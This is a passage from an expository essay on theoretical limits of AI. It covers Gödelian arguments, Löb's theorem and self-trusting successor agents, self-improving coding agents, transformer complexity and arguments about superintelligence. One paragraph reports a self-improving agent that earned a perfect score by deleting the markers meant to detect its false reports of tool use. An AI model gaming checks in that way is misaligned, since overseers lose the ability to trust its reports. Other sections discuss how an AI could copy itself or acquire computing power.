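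Lucas answered that people are inconsistent only by mistake. When they notice a contradiction, he argued, they give up a belief, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert both sides of the contradiction and any other statement. But logics for inconsistent premises show that a machine can also drop the less reliable of two conflicting beliefs. And an unnoticed contradiction does not lead a person or a machine to believe arbitrary claims.

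He also suggested that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all. Even if they do, the assumption could be false. Mathematicians have used methods from outside ordinary arithmetic to prove that it is consistent, but the proof depends on those methods being consistent too, and nobody can check their whole mind from outside it.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out another gap. Writing down G for a machine requires understanding its rules in detail, and the rules behind a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. People could then be machines without being able to find out which machines they are. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, goes further, arguing that the arithmetic Lucas claims for himself is inconsistent.

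The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Lucas therefore has the same kind of limit as the machine, yet it has no effect on how well he does philosophy or anything else. So even if people could see that a machine's G is true, this would be weak evidence that they were more intelligent than the machine.

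### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The new version runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F.
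3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove this sentence. But if I am F, then F′ contains everything I can work out on that assumption, so it should be able to.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my powers of reasoning.

Penrose went on to argue that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, probably quantum ones. Hardly anyone who rejects the first argument accepts this one.

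The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the claim to know one's own soundness is the most vulnerable part of the argument, and argues that this claim leads to a contradiction on its own. Drew McDermott, who had given up on logical AI in 1987, cited the history of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it 11 years later.

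Penrose replied that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that only the results they regard as "unassailable" have to be sound. McDermott found this word too vague. The reply also seems to leave open that a machine could match mathematicians, since a program could make mistakes, correct them and keep a shorter list of results that it marks as final.

Gödel was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thought that Gödel privately believed the first, but the theorem does not settle which is true.

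### Turing on mistakes

Alan Turing answered Lucas's argument in a 1947 talk, 14 years before Lucas published it. Turing had proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. A machine that must never be wrong will therefore sometimes have to give no answer. In the talk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes, he proposed letting the machine give occasional wrong answers instead. He said this was only fair, because human mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques.

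Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, not what a machine can reasonably believe, and this weakens Lucas's argument. A machine could note that mathematicians have used the axioms of arithmetic for over a century without finding a contradiction, conclude that the axioms are very probably consistent, and accept the Gödel sentence G for those axioms on that basis. The machine would not have proved G from the axioms, but no human has either. A logical inductor likewise gives probabilities to statements it cannot prove.

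Allowing a machine to make mistakes does not remove every limit. Suppose a machine outputs that Goldbach's conjecture is true, keeps testing even numbers, and withdraws the claim if it finds a counterexample. It will end up with the right answer either way, although it may never be able to confirm it. An infallible machine could not answer until it had a proof or a counterexample. But Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for Stably Sound Turing Machines*, proves that no computer program that may make mistakes but eventually settles on truths can decide every question of arithmetic, and there is no sign that people can either.

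### Powerful predictors that nobody can certify

An agent that never proves a theorem still has to predict the results of its actions. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines the limits of prediction for endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some computer program could generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that point. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

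No predictor can learn every sequence. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it on the digits so far and then outputs the opposite of its guess. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The program outputs 1, then 0, then 1, and so on. The predictor is wrong every time, even though the pattern is simple. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence it generates is hardly more complex than the predictor.

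Legg then asks for less: a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity. Two results hold for every number $n$:

$$K(p) > n - c \;\text{ for every } p \in P_n \qquad\qquad K(p) < n + 2\log_2(n+1) + c \;\text{ for some } p \in P_n$$

- $P_n$ is the set of predictors that can learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most $n$ bits.
- $K(p)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that does the same as $p$.
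- $c$ is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on $n$.

The inequality on the left means that a powerful predictor must itself be complex. Every predictor fails on some sequence that is only slightly more complex than the predictor. If $p$ can learn every sequence with complexity up to $n$ bits, any sequence it fails on must have complexity above $n$ bits, so the complexity of $p$ cannot be much less than $n$ bits.

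The inequality on the right means that such predictors exist and need not be much more complex than this. Of the finitely many programs with $n$ bits or fewer, some number $h$ generate endless sequences. The predictor has $h$ built in. To predict the next digit, it runs all the short programs side by side until $h$ of them have produced digits up to that position. It then finds one that matches the sequence so far and copies its next digit. Programs that stop early or generate a different sequence eventually drop out. Storing $h$ takes little more than $n$ bits. For $n = 1{,}000$, ignoring the constant, the simplest predictor that is powerful enough has between 1,000 and about 1,020 bits.

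However, no general method can calculate $h$, so Legg's proof shows that the predictor exists but not how to find it. His last theorem adds a further limit, which applies to any consistent formal system that can express the claim that a predictor belongs to $P_n$. For each such system there is a number $m$ such that, for every $n$ above $m$, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor belongs to $P_n$, even though infinitely many do.

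The proof uses a search program that goes through every proof in the formal system until it finds one showing that some predictor belongs to $P_n$, and then prints that predictor. The program is short because it needs only a description of the formal system, whose size is fixed, and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. Suppose the description takes 970 bits and $n$ is 1,000, which takes about 10 more. If the search succeeded, the program would be a 980-bit description of a predictor that needs about 1,000 bits. So the search never succeeds, which means the formal system contains no such proof.

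Legg estimates that $m$ would be around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language. That is 125 bytes, about the length of one long sentence. He concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover very powerful predictors and that at some point building them must rely mainly on experiment.

The first part of this conclusion is a little too strong. The theorem rules out certifying a predictor within a given system, but someone could still find one by luck or by trial and error, and it would work just as well uncertified. Language model developers already work by experiment, testing a model to find out what it can do.

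The theorems also concern sequences that a practical predictor doesn't need to learn. Legg proves that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th digit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute, once $n$ is large enough. After seeing $n$ digits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts the next digit from one whose output matches the digits so far. Sequences that require a complex predictor therefore take so long to generate that nobody is likely to meet them. The simple predictor would be hopelessly slow, so in practice computing time limits prediction long before these theorems apply.

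### The Gödel machine

Proof matters more to an agent that cannot act without it, such as the one the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its information about its surroundings and the utility function it should maximise. A proof searcher goes through possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite would increase expected utility. The machine then makes the change, even if this replaces the proof searcher.

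The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to look for another. Suppose the machine has 100 seconds left and earns 1 point a second. It finds a change to its code that would double this rate, for a total of 200 points. But if it could count on finding a change worth 3 points a second after 20 more seconds, waiting would earn $20 + 80 \times 3 = 260$. It may accept the first change only if it can prove that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber argues that the machine therefore never gets stuck with a change that looks good but prevents a better one.

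In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he also claims that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. This is true if humans must prove their improvements from the same axioms. But engineers make changes they cannot prove useful, keep those that work, and undo the rest. *Gödel Machines* acknowledges that some of its promised gains are possible only if their value is "provable at all".

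### Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

A machine that improves itself has to rely on the reasoning of its improved version. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult to justify by proof. Let $T$ be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems, and let $\Box S$ mean "$T$ has a proof of $S$". Then

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } S$$

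It seems harmless for a system to prove "if I have a proof of S, then S is true". Löb's theorem is that it can do so only for statements it can already prove. This follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$ but does not prove $S$.
2. Then adding "not $S$" to $T$ as an axiom gives a new system that is still consistent, since $T$ had no proof of $S$ to conflict with it.
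3. In the new system, "not $S$" and $\Box S \rightarrow S$ together imply that $T$ has no proof of $S$.
4. But if $T$ has no proof of $S$, the new system is consistent. So the new system has proved its own consistency.
5. Gödel's second theorem rules this out, so $T$ must prove $S$ after all.

If $T$ could prove that all its own proofs were reliable, it could prove $\Box S \rightarrow S$ for every sentence $S$, including "0 = 1". It would then prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

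In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-improving AI. Suppose an AI controls a city's water supply and opens a valve only after proving in $T$ that doing so is safe. It is to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule but reasons in a system $T'$.

1. The AI cannot work out in advance everything its successor will do. If it could, it would have little need for a successor.
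2. It does know that the successor will open a valve only after proving in $T'$ that this is safe.
3. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove in $T$ that if $T'$ proves an action safe, the action is safe.
4. If $T'$ is the same system as $T$, Löb's theorem applies. The AI can prove this only for actions that $T$ already proves safe, so it would have to check every action separately.
5. If $T'$ is stronger than $T$, it proves everything that $T$ proves and more, so vouching for it would mean vouching for $T$ as well.
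6. If $T'$ is suitably weaker, the AI may succeed. For example, $T$ might consist of $T'$ and an extra axiom that whatever $T'$ proves is true.

The successor faces the same problem and can approve only a successor weaker than itself. If the first AI starts with a hundred such axioms of trust, each building on the one before, they run out after a hundred generations. Later successors could be faster and know more about water, but each could prove less than the one before. Even an AI that only wanted to keep running unchanged could not justify trusting the proofs it will produce tomorrow.

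Samuel Alexander found a similar pattern when he proposed measuring the intelligence of idealised agents by ordinal numbers, which continue past the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on to $\omega$, then $\omega + 1$, and beyond. An agent's score depends on how large an ordinal it can recognise from a computer program describing that ordinal. Alexander proved that if one agent knows another's program, and knows that everything the other agent knows is true, the first agent has the higher score.

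Any descending series of ordinals ends. A step down from $\omega$, for instance, must land on a finite number, perhaps a million, and then at most a million steps remain. So a chain of agents that each designed the next and knew it to be truthful must also end. Alexander took this as evidence that machines could not keep designing more intelligent machines without limit. But his measure ignores speed and practical skill, and his result does not apply to an agent that builds a successor without knowing that the successor is truthful.

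### Ways round the problem

An agent could compare its successor with itself instead of proving that the successor's reasoning is sound. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* treats the agent as a player that must avoid losing. The agent accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor will not lose in fewer steps than the agent itself would. This is easy to prove for an exact copy, so the agent can go on running, and it can also accept modified versions of itself.

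But a looser kind of trust can go wrong. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent that must press a button at some point, no matter when. Each day it reasons that it can wait until tomorrow, because tomorrow's version will make sure that someone presses the button. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

Other researchers use probability instead of proof. An agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor's reasoning without claiming to have proved it sound, so Löb's theorem does not directly apply. Logical inductors, for example, learn to trust their own future probabilities. Some people who worked on proof-based solutions now prefer this approach.

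The problem may also never arise in practice. Programmers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, although no method works for all programs. People hire assistants, teach students and make plans for next year without a proof that anyone's reasoning is sound, including their own. Löb's theorem seriously restricts only an agent that insists on such a proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

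*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. It argues that most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial beforehand. For instance, a new tool for running tests may help a programming agent in the set-up it was designed for but confuse the agent in another.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a short program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Each round then goes like this:

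1. The system picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but any agent has some chance.
2. That agent examines records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It adds the agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

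Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real software problems, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They also tried the best SWE-bench agent with language models that it had not used during the run:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
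| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

These scores are low by late-2026 standards, but the gains came entirely from changes the agents had made to their own code. The changes let them view part of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, so the improvement was not limited to one benchmark.

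Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes, so the self-modification itself made a difference. Keeping the weaker agents also helped. Two versions in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their predecessors, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

The underlying language model and the procedure for choosing agents did not change during the experiment, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The experiment therefore shows that a system can improve itself without proofs, but it does not show that the system can keep improving indefinitely.

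Several later systems take the idea further. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, from about the same time, reports a rise in score from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), their system therefore also considers how an agent's descendants perform. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another successor, Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the procedure that makes the changes.

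### Being able to do something and being able to prove it

Suppose two engineers are equally skilled, but one accepts an extra axiom of arithmetic that lets her prove some statements about whole numbers that her colleague cannot. The axiom doesn't help her build better bridges. Her colleague would be at a disadvantage only if he had to prove one of those statements, or if he refused to build anything without a proof that his own reasoning was sound.

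An AI's abilities also don't depend on what people can prove about it. Nobody has proved that KataGo will beat a given professional at Go, but it almost certainly will. For the same reason, an AI might be dangerous even if nobody could prove that it was.

Proof has an advantage over testing when people need assurance, because a proof covers cases that nobody has tried. KataGo still had its blind spot for surrounded rings after playing millions of games against itself. A different problem arose in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, meant to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect false reports.

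The agent did get a high score on that test, so a proof that it would do so would not have helped. People would have needed a proof that its reports were true, which would have required defining a true report precisely enough for a formal system. Simpler properties are easier to define. For example, engineers can sometimes prove that a program never writes outside its own folder, even if they can't prove anything about how intelligent it is.

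## Limits set by how much a system can compute

Gödel's theorems limit what a system can prove even if it runs forever. Most systems have limited time, and many questions that logic can settle take more steps than they can complete. A language model that must answer at once can take very few steps.

### Answering without working

Today's leading language models are built on the transformer, a neural network that processes all the words of a prompt in parallel through a fixed series of layers. Each layer combines information from different words and passes the result to the next. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of work before it produces its first token, whether the question is "what is 2 + 2?" or ten pages long. A longer question increases the amount of parallel work in each round but not the number of rounds.

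In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what such a network can compute. They proved that if its numbers have roughly the limited precision that real models use, it can solve only problems in a class called $TC^0$. A problem is in $TC^0$ if simple circuits can solve it under three conditions:

- Each gate in the circuit switches on when at least a certain number of its inputs are on.
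- The number of layers stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

These circuits can count, sort, multiply and divide, but some problems seem to need more layers as the input gets longer. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives two examples: finding the result of a long series of rearrangements of five objects, and deciding whether two points in a maze are connected. Both are at least as hard as any problem in $NC^1$, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits in which each gate has two inputs and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

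Concluding that a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve these problems requires assuming that $NC^1$ contains a problem that $TC^0$ does not. Most researchers believe this, but *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats it as an assumption.

### Following the cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and somebody keeps swapping two of them:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
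| First and second | B A C D E |
| Second and fifth | B E C D A |
| First and third | C E B D A |
| Fourth and fifth | C E B A D |

A person who follows the swaps one at a time needs 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A group working in parallel can finish faster. One person combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while another combines the next two, and a third then combines their results. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

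With two cups there is a much better shortcut, because all that matters is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can work that out. Similar but more complicated shortcuts exist for three and four cups. In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in $NC^1$, so if the assumption is right, no such shortcut exists for five.

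The difficulty extends beyond a few unusual series. *Ceiling of a Task* uses a method that makes any series of rearrangements look random. You add a random rearrangement after the first item and undo it just before the second, then do the same at every later join. The additions cancel out, so the final order is the same, but each item now looks random. A network that was right about nearly every random series could therefore solve any series, which no network of fixed depth can do for all lengths if the assumption holds.

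These results describe what happens as the series grows without limit. They do not explain why a particular model loses track after 50 swaps, since 50 swaps need only six rounds of pairing and large models have dozens of layers. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track the cups if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. So current models probably have enough layers for any series they are likely to be given, and probably fail because training has not taught them to use the layers this way.

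### Writing down the steps

A chain of thought removes the limit on rounds. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, and the model goes through all its layers again to produce the next one. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 80,000 rounds of work in sequence. To follow the cups, it can write out the new order after each swap. Each new order is easy to work out because it depends only on the previous order and the next swap.

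Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for a question of length $n$:

| Tokens written before answering | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $TC^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best |
| About $n$ | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of $n$ |

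The last row means that a transformer has no special handicap if it can write enough text. In principle, its designers don't need to add a logic engine or a separate memory. But the theorems show only that some transformer with suitable connections exists, and training might not find those connections.

The tokens have this effect only if they carry information forward. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to write rows of dots before answering. The dots helped with some problems because they let the network do more computation in parallel. But since every dot is the same, the dots could not record results. They therefore added no rounds of computation, and the network was still confined to $TC^0$.

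In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested how well large models could solve fairly easy mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a good school competitor three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling about every nine months. Another AI model estimated how long the problems would take people, so these times are rough. Repeating the problem several times in the prompt raised Opus 4.5's score from about 45% to 51%, even though it still wrote no reasoning.

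In January 2026 he tested models on questions that chain facts together, such as "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without writing anything down, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions. On four-step questions, every model did about as well as chance. The questions used facts that the models could recall, so a model would do much better if it could first write down intermediate answers such as "86".

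Newer models still gain a lot from extra reasoning in mathematics, but much less when they have to read an image, as Kelly and colleagues found with their easy questions. A model therefore reasons much worse when it cannot write down its steps, and a test that doesn't allow written steps is a poor measure of what the model could achieve as an agent.

### Problems that are slow for everyone

Writing more helps only if a fairly short solution exists. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, though finding them might take far longer. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

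The best-known problem in NP is close to the earlier problem of checking a set of beliefs for contradictions. *OpenAI Used AI to Refute a Basic Assumption of Computer Science* (Xu, 2026) describes it with a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule. Anyone can check a proposed setting quickly, but a few hundred switches have more possible settings than the visible universe has atoms.

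In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. Researchers relied on this conjecture for nearly three decades. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false by finding methods whose running time grows more slowly. Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version of the proof completely unreadable, and he and Paturi joined a team that rewrote it.

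The new methods have no practical use yet. Anthropic's method is faster than trying every setting only for puzzles with more than $10^{10{,}000}$ switches, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). But the discovery of these methods is a reason to be careful about limits based only on the fact that nobody has found a faster method.

P could still equal NP. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that none of the results OpenAI released on 6 October brought an answer closer. Seven weeks later, after many more proofs, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

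One of those proofs established a similar limit for arithmetic. It compares two numbers that one can calculate from a square table. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc \qquad\qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

Larger tables have more terms, but the determinant and the permanent still differ only in their signs. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts for calculating it quickly. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved in November that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size.

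### The cost of multiplying matrices

The most exact of the new limits concerns matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns by the school method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to larger matrices reduces the total to about $n^{2.81}$.

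Researchers spent the next five decades lowering the exponent. It could not go below 2, because the answer contains $n^2$ numbers, and many expected 2 to be the true value. The exponent had reached about 2.371 by 2024, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). An OpenAI model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026 and proved in November that it can go no lower.

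The proof of the lower bound is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, using it repeatedly would shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which two separate checkers accepted.

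This is how many steps each exponent implies for matrices with a million rows and columns, ignoring constant factors:

| Exponent | Steps when $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|
| 3 (school method) | $10^{18}$ |
| 2.81 (Strassen, 1969) | $7 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 2.371 (the record in 2024) | $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 2.25 (the true value) | $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 2 (what many expected) | $10^{12}$ |

At this size, a method with the best possible exponent would therefore be only about five times better than the 2024 record, and no level of intelligence can improve on that exponent. Maier adds that even at a fixed size, any method needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions, or about 16 trillion here.

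The theorem applies to methods that find the exact product of any two matrices by ordinary arithmetic on their entries. Engineers can often avoid that task. If most of the entries are zero, for example, there is much less to multiply. Checking a product also takes less computation than finding it. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a random test that takes about $n^2$ steps and catches a wrong product at least half the time. After 20 tests, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million.

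### The argument that superintelligence would run into these limits

Some people have argued that such limits would keep even a superintelligence from doing much better than we do. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the argument in order to attack it. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve, such as planning, proving theorems and learning, are computationally hard.
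2. Anyone can solve hard problems only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So superintelligent AI would have only small effects on the world.

The writer Ramez Naam used a version of this argument against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

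Branwen replies that the AI could at least copy itself, producing a successor with 100% of its intelligence. By the same arithmetic, the original team, with an intelligence of 1, could never have designed a mind better than itself. Naam's later model, in which each improvement is harder than the last, is more plausible. But it holds the AI's computing power fixed, and an AI could get more by earning money or finding better chips.

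The conclusion about superintelligence needs all of the first five claims, and Branwen thinks that every one of them is doubtful or false.

### Good answers to hard problems

The first two claims are about finding perfect answers to the worst cases. In the travelling salesman problem, for instance, the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns home. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion routes, and no known method is fast for every map. Yet Branwen reports that researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 places, and that by 2007 they had a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest.

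Puzzles with switches are also often easier than they look. A truth table for 140 statements would take a fast computer trillions of trillions of years, but software for planning problems has handled puzzles with over a million switches and 100 million rules, because patterns in real problems let it rule out most settings early. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) therefore treats a proof that a problem is among the hardest in NP as a reason to try other approaches, whereas textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up.

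The former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold suggested that hard mathematics would always leave work for people, though he acknowledged that computers had mastered chess and Go. Branwen points out that chess and Go have the same kind of computational hardness that was supposed to protect mathematics from automation. The theorems AI proved in 2026 support Branwen's point, although Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received.

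### Speed and constant factors

Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ enormously, because the theory ignores how long each step takes. Branwen thinks that better code and specialised chips can make a program many times faster, and that an AI could also simply buy more computers. How far this gets an agent depends on the problem. Suppose an AI has a thousand times as much computing power as its rival:

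| Steps needed for a problem of size $n$ | Largest problem the AI can solve |
|---|---|
| $n$ | 1,000 times larger |
| $n^{2.25}$ | 22 times larger |
| $n^3$ | 10 times larger |
| $2^n$ | Larger by only about 10 |

So the third claim is roughly right about the last row. If the only way to find a secret key is to try every possibility, making the key ten bits longer cancels out the AI's thousandfold advantage. But this protection depends on there being no shortcut, which is usually assumed rather than proven. Aaronson expects AI to discover algorithms that break encryption systems now in use.

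An AI would not have to solve the hardest problems perfectly to outdo people. Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, wrote that to defeat humanity, robots would need only better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones we evolved.

### Changing the problem

An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. If a warehouse robot is bad at recognising its surroundings, its owners can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car with worse vision than a person's can use laser sensors to measure distances directly.

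Branwen gives a similar example from encryption. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency has got round encryption that it cannot break mathematically by intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, stealing keys by hacking, and slipping weaknesses into software. The difficulty of the underlying mathematics was often one of the least important protections for the data.

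This is probably Branwen's strongest reply, because it applies even to problems that are truly exponential. But the agent needs enough access to change the situation, and a program that can only read and answer questions cannot, for example, paint lines on a floor.

### Small advantages that add up

The fourth and fifth claims are about rewards, which complexity theory does not cover. An athlete wins a race by a fraction of a second and takes the whole prize. In chess, a player who is slightly better at choosing each move will win most games. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. The usual formula gives Komodo's expected score in a single game:

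$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(2882 - 3358)/400}} \approx 0.94$$

If we ignore draws, Komodo would lose about one game in 17, but only about one five-game match in 500.

Small advantages also multiply when a result depends on many steps. Suppose a project has ten stages, and its output is proportional to how well each one goes. A team that is 10% better at every stage will produce about 2.6 times as much ($1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$). The team can then invest the extra output in better tools.

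Comparing people with cats suggests that diminishing returns do not prevent large effects. A person has about 113 times as many brain cells as a cat, and in Branwen's view each added cell probably contributed less than the one before. Yet people, not cats, took over most of the planet. The comparison is loose, because people also have language, hands and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, but it still counts as evidence.

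An AI might not need to be better than humans at any single task either. Training a human Go champion takes 15 years or more, but anyone with the hardware can copy a Go program in moments. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could together do a great deal of engineering.

These replies show that one cannot calculate a superintelligence's power from a table of complexity classes, but they do not show that it would be powerful. Branwen says a real estimate would have to trace how computing power improves performance on particular tasks, and then how much money, influence or military strength that performance brings.

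### Whether all universal reasoners can reach the same results

The British physicist David Deutsch doubts that an AI could ever think in a way that is beyond people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers" and argues that they can come to understand anything that anyone can understand. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In 1936 Turing described a machine that can run any possible program, given enough time and memory.
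2. A person with enough paper can follow the steps of any program too.
3. Whatever an AI does when it reasons, it is running a program.
4. So a person could in principle carry out the same reasoning and reach the same result.
5. The AI can therefore be better only in speed and memory, and people can increase their own by using computers.

Deutsch thinks explaining things takes creativity as well as the ability to follow instructions. He thinks a mind either has this creativity, as people do, and can keep improving its explanations without limit, or lacks it, as other animals do. If he is right, no step from human to superhuman would resemble the step from ape to human.

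The second step is true only with unlimited time and paper. A language model with 100 billion connections does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one per second, without sleep, a person would need over 6,000 years to work out one token. Branwen makes the same point with an ant. It might be able to work through everything that people do if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks, but no ant will ever have them.

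Even then, the understanding might be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. A clerk could follow a chess program's instructions and beat a grandmaster without knowing that the numbers on the page represented a game. The fourth step shows that the person can reach the AI's result without showing that they would share its understanding. Deutsch needs his separate claim about creativity to show that they would, and Turing's machine doesn't support that claim.

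It is also hard to say who counts as universal. If some people could never rediscover quantum physics on their own, however long they had, then either they are not universal explainers or there is a sharp line somewhere between them and Einstein. Deutsch could answer that people differ in interests, upbringing and habits of thought, all of which they could change with enough time, but this is hard to test because nobody lives long enough.

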